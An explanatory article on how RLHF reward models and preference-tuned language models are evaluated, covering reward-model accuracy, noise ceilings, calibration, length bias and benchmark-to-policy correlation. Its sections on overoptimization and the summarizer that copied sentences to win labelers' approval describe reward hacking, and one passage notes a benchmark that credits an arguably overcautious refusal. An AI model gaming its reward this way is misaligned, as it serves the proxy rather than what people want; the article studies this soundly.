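# Evaluating Language Models Trained on Human Preferences

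## What does it mean for preference-based fine-tuning to have worked?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using records of which answers people preferred. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Developers use preference-based fine-tuning because people can often recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one or specify a rule for producing one.

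Preference-based fine-tuning starts with a pretrained model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

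### The pipeline

The pipeline took its standard form in InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its pretrained model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. One copy of the resulting model stays frozen as the reference model. Another copy becomes the policy, the model under training. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the actions are answers to a prompt.

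The contractors next ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. One reason to ask for rankings instead of marks out of ten comes from early experiments by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they report that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores and that comparisons were almost as useful.

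Developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Usually it is a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

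Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is 0.69, so the formula gives a 69% chance that a rater prefers A. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to each recorded choice. This pair contributes 0.37 to the average if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. In the second case, fitting pushes the two scores toward each other.

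The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would imply the same 69%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves this probability unchanged. An average reward of 3 therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. The scores also don't distinguish between raters who are all mildly unsure and a population in which 69% firmly prefer A and 31% firmly prefer B.

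In the last stage developers train the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from the reference model:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It measures the policy's drift from the reference model in units called nats, and developers have to estimate it from samples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) uses the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model was fitted.

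The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for one summarization dataset and 0.03 for another. At 0.1, an answer that the policy has made 20 times likelier than it was under the reference model loses 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3, from its score. The exact solution shows how light this penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues write the optimal policy as the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the pair above, with β at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by e^8, or about 3,000. A 69% preference among raters becomes near certainty in the policy's output, and an error of 0.8 in the scores would shift the odds just as much. Actual training can stop well short of this optimum, as it did when Ziegler and colleagues tested their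 method on a reward they knew exactly.

### PPO, best-of-n and DPO

The last stage usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of those that scored better than expected while keeping each update small. In best-of-n sampling, the developer instead samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights.

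Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. It inverts the formula for the optimal policy to express the scores in terms of the policy, as β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs, increasing the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

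Preference training is now usually one stage among several. Lambert describes current practice as a combination of supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the result, as it can for many mathematics problems. A finished model may therefore perform much better than its pretrained base model even if the preference stage added little. Measuring that stage's contribution requires comparing the model just before and just after it.

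### Why a rising reward proves little

The average reward-model score normally rises during PPO. This is evidence that the optimizer works, and a flat score would suggest a fault. But the score would rise just as readily if the reward model gave bad answers high scores, because training shifts probability toward whatever scores high. Scoring the policy on fresh prompts guards against memorized prompts but does little to solve this problem, because the scores still come from the same reward model, with the same errors.

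*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score is a proxy reward for a quality that nobody can compute. In a simple case from the paper, the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high scores then selects partly for high quality and partly for high noise. The share of the apparent gain that is real is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If noise and quality have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, the answer is 1.6 points above average.

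In this simple case, quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. With real reward models, quality can fall as the score rises. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies more and more strongly against an early reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries better, but eventually the scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. Researchers call this failure overoptimization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the ground truth reward in RLHF, which developers cannot access, from the proxy reward, which they maximize in the hope that the ground truth reward will also rise.

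### From what people want to what users get

The reward model is only one of the places where quality can get lost. The whole chain runs:

what people want → their recorded preferences → the reward model → the policy → its users

None of the common metrics tests whether the recorded preferences reflect what people want, and they can fail to do so even when every later step goes well. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarizer with 60,000 human comparisons. On a dataset of Reddit posts, labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the post, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences beat the human summaries 97% of the time. The labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, and checking for copying is quick. Copying did help with accuracy. The researchers judged 26 of 30 of the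 model's Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a supervised model. Even so, they concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had meant to teach.

This step can be tested, at some expense. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, then labeled a sample of comparisons themselves. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This checks whether the labels reflect what the researchers wanted, but leaves open whose preferences should count. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's labelers were contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The prompts came from customers on a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI employees. The labelers' priorities also changed, from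 helpfulness when producing training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

Held-out preference accuracy tests the step from records to reward model. It is the share of preference pairs, kept out of training, on which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Any flaw in the records carries over to this measure, so a reward model that perfectly predicted the copy-loving labelers would reach 100%. The answers in the test pairs also tend to come from other models, whereas PPO needs scores for the policy's own current answers. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on other models' answers may be a misleading guide to accuracy on the policy's own. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind and reports that choosing the top-ranked reward model does not ensure a good policy after training.

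KL divergence measures how far training against the reward model has moved the policy, not whether the policy has improved. If the value is large, the policy may now produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. A small value is less reassuring than it looks. Gao and colleagues note that a slight but well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior substantially while adding little KL, and that other changes can raise KL without affecting the reward at all.

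Human raters can compare the policy's answers directly, without the reward model. Of the four measurements, this comes closest to testing whether people prefer those answers, provided that the raters are not simply the people who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues called evaluation by the same labelers "perilous", because it shows that the model has fitted those labelers' judgments but not whether the judgments were good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore brought in a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Both kinds of raters still differ from users, because they read prompts that other people wrote and have to guess what those people wanted.

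Automated benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval test the same thing as human comparison, but they replace the human rater with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade answers or choose between them. This makes evaluation cheap and repeatable, but someone must also establish how well the judge agrees with people. Benchmarks with fixed answer keys can instead reveal abilities that the training has damaged.

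### A working definition

Preference for the new answers is not enough to show that fine-tuning worked, because training can also damage a model's other abilities. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but ordinary PPO training had lowered performance on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax". They recovered much, but not all, of it by mixing updates on pretraining text into PPO training, which worked better than increasing the KL penalty.

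Preference-based fine-tuning has worked if people have good reason to prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's, and the policy's other abilities have not declined too much. A recorded vote is not enough to show good reason. The rater should still prefer the answer after learning what they had missed, for instance that a source does not support a claim, or that the summary is the first three sentences of the post. The people must include the model's users as well as its paid raters. No formula determines how much decline is acceptable, and a company that sells translation could reasonably reject a model that a general chat service would gladly release.

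## How accurate can a reward model be on held-out preferences?

Developers can measure held-out preference accuracy before they train any policy against the reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it with half credit for ties:

accuracy = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

If ties count as half correct, a reward model that gives every answer the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing. People disagree about many pairs, so no reward model is likely to reach 100% on ordinary human labels. The best possible accuracy varies between test sets, so 70% may be mediocre on one and close to the maximum on another.

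### Choosing what to hold out

When preference pairs come from rankings, all pairs from a prompt should go on the same side of the split between training and test data. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them, so drawing test pairs at random would leave nearly every test answer in the training set as well. A reward model that has learned that A beat B and B beat C has already learned most of what it needs to rank A above C. Ouyang and colleagues found a related problem in training, where pairs from one ranking were so strongly correlated that their reward model overfitted in a single pass over the shuffled data, so they processed all pairs from a prompt together.

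Splitting by prompt tests whether the reward model can handle new requests. The test is unreliable if held-out prompts are near-copies of training prompts, as when a customer submits the same template many times with different names. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening, kept at most 200 prompts per user, and placed each user's prompts entirely in the training, validation or test set. A search for shared openings still misses paraphrases that begin differently.

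Near-copies of training pairs can inflate held-out accuracy a lot, because reward models can memorize. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRe, a method that fits a separate reward function for each user. LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs and 61% on held-out pairs. If a tenth of the held-out pairs had been copies of training pairs, the measured held-out accuracy would have been about 65%.

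Holding out some labelers tests whether the reward model has learned more than the habits of the people who supplied its training data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating so that each group was held out once. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% (±0.4) on labelers from the training groups to 69.6% (±0.9) on the held-out group. But these labelers had all passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be for people outside that pool.

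Developers can also hold out every answer written by certain models, because the reward model will soon have to score a policy whose answers it has never seen. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, compared the scores of five reward models with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Models with higher Arena ratings generally got higher scores, but a few scored far higher than their ratings justified, including Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2. These models had all gone through preference optimization. An accuracy figure averaged over many models would hide these errors.

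Splitting preference data by date tests whether a reward model stays accurate as the policy changes. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected preferences in weekly batches and held out 1,000 examples from each, while the policy that wrote the answers kept improving. Its researchers warn that accuracy can degrade quickly on a newer policy's answers unless the reward model gets new data. Training on the earlier weeks and testing on the latest one measures this drop in accuracy. Dates also matter for public test sets, because a base model may have seen them during pretraining. To reduce this risk, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released no earlier than a month before the base model.

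### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect reward model will mispredict some labels, because labelers disagree. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% agreement for the data behind their summarization reward model.

Agreement between labelers gives an estimate of the highest attainable accuracy. Suppose that for each pair there is a majority preference, the answer that most labelers would choose, and that any single label matches it with probability q. Two independent labelers agree when both match the majority or both depart from it:

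agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting agreement to 0.73 and solving for q gives (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2, or about 0.84. A reward model that always picked the majority's answer would therefore score about 84% against single labels. By this estimate, InstructGPT's reward model, at 72.4%, was about 12 points below the best possible score.

In practice, q varies from pair to pair, though the calculation assumes it is constant. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries on which annotators split 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. The Bradley-Terry model also implies unequal noise, since it gives either answer a 50% chance of being preferred when their scores are equal and makes the preference nearly certain when their scores are very different. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based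 Reward Modeling* (2024) accordingly simulates labelers who make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality.

When q varies from pair to pair, the ceiling is the average of q, while agreement equals ½ plus twice the average of (q − ½)². Squaring gives extra weight to the clear-cut pairs, so 73% agreement corresponds to a lower ceiling than it would if q were constant. In the extreme case, labelers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 54%. They agree on all of the first group and half of the second, so both their agreement and a perfect reward model's accuracy are 73%. The true ceiling lies somewhere between 73% and 84%. If it were near 73%, InstructGPT's reward model would already have been close to the highest accuracy possible on its labelers' preferences.

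Collecting several labels per pair helps narrow this range. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three labelers on part of their data, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If noise were equal on every pair, and the researchers were as noisy as the labelers, agreement would have risen to about 78%. In the extreme case it would not have risen, because the majority of three random choices is still random. The extreme case is therefore wrong for these summaries, though one such comparison can't determine the ceiling exactly.

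Developers also change the highest accuracy a reward model can reach when they choose which pairs to keep. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) averages the three most similar annotations of each pair and drops pairs whose average is near zero, such as one rated −1, −1 and 1. A test set filtered this way is easier, so accuracy on it is not comparable with accuracy on unfiltered votes. Such filtering may not help training. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but that including the low-confidence labels was still better than leaving them out.

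### Clear preferences and close calls

Meta's results for Llama 2 show how much accuracy depends on the pairs. Its annotators chose an answer and also marked how much better it was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, with these results, in percent, on the matching test sets:

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
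|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |

Both reward models did little better than guessing on pairs that the annotators could hardly tell apart. This is expected when noise varies from pair to pair, and Meta notes that annotators also agreed more often on the clearer pairs. The 63.2% average therefore depends on the mix of pairs as well as the quality of the reward model. The same helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80.0% on another public dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, so the accuracies of two reward models are comparable only when measured on the same test set.

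Other developers reported similar figures. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports about 65% accuracy on an internal test set and only a marginal gain from a larger reward model, whereas the accuracy of Meta's reward models was still rising with model size and data.

### Recent reward models on new human data

In later work, accuracy on everyday human choices is still well below 100%. *DualEval* (2026) compares the predictions of two reward models, one public and one proprietary, with human votes on arena prompts, excluding ties. Over all 891 pairs, the public model predicted the winner about 62% of the time and the proprietary model about 75%. Their respective accuracies were 57.3% and 73.9% on coding pairs, 59.6% and 74.2% on generic ones, 65.5% and 71.5% on miscellaneous ones, and 70.8% and 87.5% on mathematics pairs.

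Eldagla and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a widely used open reward model, on Community Alignment, a dataset from a study of 15,000 people in five countries. The model correctly ranked 64.0% of held-out pairs from a sample of 200 English-language users. Fitting a new scoring layer to part of the same data raised this to 67%, so some of the shortfall came from differences between the original model's training population and the test population.

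Accuracy also varies by task. For *Open Rubric System* (2026), human evaluators labeled new pairs of answers to factual questions and to writing tasks. The open reward model Internlm2-20b-reward scored 67.8% on the questions and 60.3% on writing, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 56.1% on the questions and 66.5% on writing. RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B, which generates written reasoning before choosing an answer, scored 73.1% on the questions and 84.3% on writing. Another reward model scored 29.7% on writing, so in about 70% of the writing pairs it preferred the answer people had rejected.

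Much higher figures usually come from benchmarks with clearer right answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists reward models trained on different public preference datasets. Most of these models score between 57% and 69% on the human-preference part of the PPE benchmark, but between 74% and 88% on RewardBench, the predecessor of Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2.

Small test sets make many of these comparisons uncertain. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%. *DualEval* had only 195 coding pairs, and the interval around the public model's 57.3% extends almost to 50%. The proprietary model's lead of nearly 17 points in coding is too large to attribute to chance, but chance could have explained a lead of two or three points.

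The formula understates the uncertainty when pairs share a prompt. Ranking nine answers to a prompt produces 36 pairs, so a thousand such pairs come from only 28 prompts, and one unusual prompt can shift 36 results at once. Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole prompts and measuring how much the accuracy varies. When two reward models are tested on the same pairs, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong, so the comparison can detect a smaller difference than two separate intervals suggest.

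### Calibration

Accuracy measures how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, but not by how much. The size of the difference matters in training, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a probability and the policy is rewarded in proportion to the difference. A reward model is calibrated if those probabilities match how often people prefer each answer. For example, people should prefer the first answer in about 70% of the pairs where the model predicts a 70% chance that they will.

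Expected calibration error is a common summary of how closely a reward model's predicted probabilities match its accuracy. Evaluators group the pairs by predicted probability, find the gap between average predicted probability and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a reward model gives its higher-scored answer a 60% chance of being preferred on 600 pairs and is right on 58% of them, and gives a 90% chance on another 400 pairs and is right on 75%. The gaps are 2 and 15 points, so the error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 15 = 7.2 points, of which 6 come from overconfidence on the 400 pairs with 90% predictions.

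Multiplying every score by ten would not change a reward model's accuracy. A score difference of 0.8, which implies a 69% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, would become 8 and imply a 99.97% chance. In policy training, this is equivalent to dividing the KL coefficient β by ten. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore change a policy by very different amounts.

Random label errors also distort a reward model's probabilities before they reduce its accuracy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of the training data and found that accuracy held steady up to a point. This is plausible because, if a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, a pair on which people would divide 90 to 10 appears in the data as 74 to 26. The preferred answer still has a majority, so the reward model can learn the right ranking, but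 with less confidence. One remedy for poor calibration is to record how strongly people prefer an answer. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on graded preferences were better calibrated and less confident about subtle differences.

Researchers can also check predicted probabilities for whole language models. Zhu and colleagues averaged a reward model's predictions over many prompts to estimate how often one language model should beat another, then compared that rate with the one implied by Arena ratings. For Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO against GPT-4o-mini, the Skywork reward model's error was 64% of the largest possible error. The prompts came from a different source than the Arena votes, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

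### Always choosing the longer answer

An accuracy of 65% is less impressive if a trivial rule does almost as well. The usual baseline is to pick the longer answer. In the test data of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), this rule would pick the preferred answer in 58% of pairs. The baseline differs between datasets, so evaluators need to compute it for their own.

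A reward model can beat the baseline and still rely on length, so the same paper reports accuracy separately for pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which the shorter one did. If the longer answer won in 58% of pairs, a reward model could score 70% overall by getting 85% of those pairs right and 49% of the rest, which is about chance. Earlier reward models often relied on length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that scores correlated strongly with length on sets of human, automatically derived and machine-generated preferences.

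Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried removing the effect of answer length on scores after training. (They use "calibration" to mean removing a bias, not matching predicted probabilities to outcomes.) They estimated the average score a reward model gives to answers of each length and subtracted it. Across 33 reward models, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.1 points on average, with changes ranging from −1.0 to 9.2. The method assumes that length is unrelated to real quality. It helps on benchmarks where that roughly holds, but where users want thorough answers, it would remove part of what they value from the score.

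### Error or taste

The noise ceiling treats every vote against the majority as a mistake, but many of these votes are not mistakes. If 69% of people firmly prefer answer A and 31% firmly prefer B, a reward model with one score per answer can be right for at most 69% of them. A reward model that also took the person's identity as input could be right for everyone. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have no stable preference to report, and that researchers should check whether one exists before building reward models for individuals.

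*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on cases in which a user's personal taste is real and known. It uses 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a list of points that the user wanted covered. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote a "preferred" answer that followed the list and a "rejected" answer that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators rated both on a scale of 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 for coverage of the user's points, and the rejected ones averaged about 1.5. The rejected answers still averaged between 4.3 and 4.7 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness.

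Reward models that saw only the question and the answers did moderately well. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest score in any of the three subjects, 75.9%, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored between 67% and 72%. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the user's list, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. But adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered reward models' scores. Using a second model trained to infer the list from those questions reversed the drop and often raised scores above their original level.

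A reward model given no information about the user should not be able to detect a purely personal preference, so scores well above 50% need explaining. Ma and colleagues attribute them to overlap between what one user wants and what most people want, such as clear structure or practical advice. Their ratings suggest another cause, since preferred answers also got higher marks for general quality, by as much as 0.67 points for helpfulness in the society questions. Style may contribute a little. Simple classifiers given only function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, reached 61% to 65%, but rewording the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by no more than about two points.

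The near-perfect scores with the list show that the labels are consistent with the lists, which is expected because the answers were written to follow or avoid them. They don't show that real users' choices are equally predictable. Eldagla and colleagues looked for individual taste in real votes from Community Alignment and PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries. They split each user's reward function into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed held-out accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and restricting the analysis to users with more than 200 pairs made no difference.

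The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On artificial users with opposed tastes, a user's own reward function scored 91% and a single shared one scored 52%. But Eldagla and colleagues point out that the method could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the underlying model represents in another way. Having the same users judge the same pairs twice would help show whether their disagreement comes from taste or noise. If people repeat their own choices much more often than they match other people's, they have individual tastes that a better reward model could learn. If they don't, the noise ceiling applies to personalized reward models too.

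## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

A reward model that gets most preferences backward will train a bad policy. But among reasonably accurate reward models, small differences in accuracy don't reliably predict which one will train the best policy. In several experiments, reward models with nearly equal accuracy produced very different policies, and some of the most accurate ones barely improved the policy at all.

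### The public benchmarks

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same pairs of answers. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first to be widely used. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model's score is its accuracy on these pairs. Many of the pairs come from existing tests of language models, including MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Others pair a correct program with a buggy one, or a refusal with an answer that complies with the request.

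RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the answers to test whether presentation changes the reward model's choice. RMB takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and uses an LLM judge to decide which answers are better. A high score on RMB therefore shows that the reward model's choices match the judge's, which may not match people's preferences.

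*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following, each with 32 answers sampled from a single language model. Programs can check these answers, so the labels don't depend on anyone's taste. The reward model has to distinguish between answers from the same model, as it will when it is used to train a language model.

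### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from unpublished prompts that people had written to chatbots. They checked for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. If the same prompts appeared in the reward-model benchmark and in the tests of the finished policy, the two scores could agree for that reason alone. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | How the researchers labeled answers |
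|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction-following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Programs checked the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request it should not fulfill | Written rubrics, then a manual check |
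| Focus | 495 | Answers the question as asked | Wrong answers came from altered versions of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several valid answers | Manual check |

Except in Ties, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, which is harder than choosing between two answers. Random guessing succeeds on 25% of prompts. A reward model that scores the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, would succeed on only 0.9³, or 73%, of prompts. Four-way scores are therefore not comparable with accuracy on pairs.

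Ties uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct ones. If a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "brown" 0.4, it passes both tests, because green beats brown by 1.2 while the two correct answers differ by only 0.4. If green had scored 0.9, the ranking would still be right, but the model would fail the second test, because red would beat green by 1.1 and green would beat brown by only 0.5. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by switching from green to red than by switching from brown to green.

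The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. Each Ties prompt therefore counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt. These are some of the leading scores that Malik and colleagues published, in percent:

| Reward model | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Math | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
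| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |

The leader has 8 billion parameters, a ninth as many as the runner-up. It scored 66.3% on precise instructions, but this is based on 160 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 74%. The Safety scores also need careful interpretation, because every prompt there pairs one answer that declines with three that comply, and a reward model that always preferred declining would get a perfect score. In one example, the right answer is a refusal to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun, which some users would consider overcautious.

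### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in best-of-n sampling. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. For each of 113 reward models, the researchers graded only the answers it scored highest. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests.

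That is a strong relationship, but the experiment was set up to reveal one. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The 113 reward models, many of them variants the researchers had trained themselves, also varied widely in quality. The benchmark will probably be less informative for a developer choosing among five good reward models.

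### Training with PPO

PPO gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT and averaged each trained model's scores on nine tests. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
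| Built on Tülu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained only on Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the top row, benchmark scores differed by 19 points and PPO results by 1.2. The reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. Once a reward model was decent, a higher benchmark score did not visibly improve the policy.

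The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and were also the best at picking from 16 answers. But in PPO they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with more than 5 for each of the nine, even though Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both built on Llama 3.1 8B Base. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap.

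The mix of reward models in such a study can reverse its conclusion. Across all 17, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.72. Without the three trained on flipped labels, it is about −0.72, although the correlation with best-of-16 results for the same 14 models is still about 0.66. A developer could use the benchmark to identify a broken reward model, but training against the highest scorer here would have produced one of the worst policies.

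Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so these figures wouldn't show any decline later in training. They advise developers to train their own model with the data and training method of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading that reward model.

### Asking Arena users

The tests above measure skills, while Frick and colleagues used human votes to measure whether people like the answers. They took nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench and used each one to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer in a training pair, and another answer, drawn at random by rank, became the rejected one. The training was otherwise the same for all nine copies.

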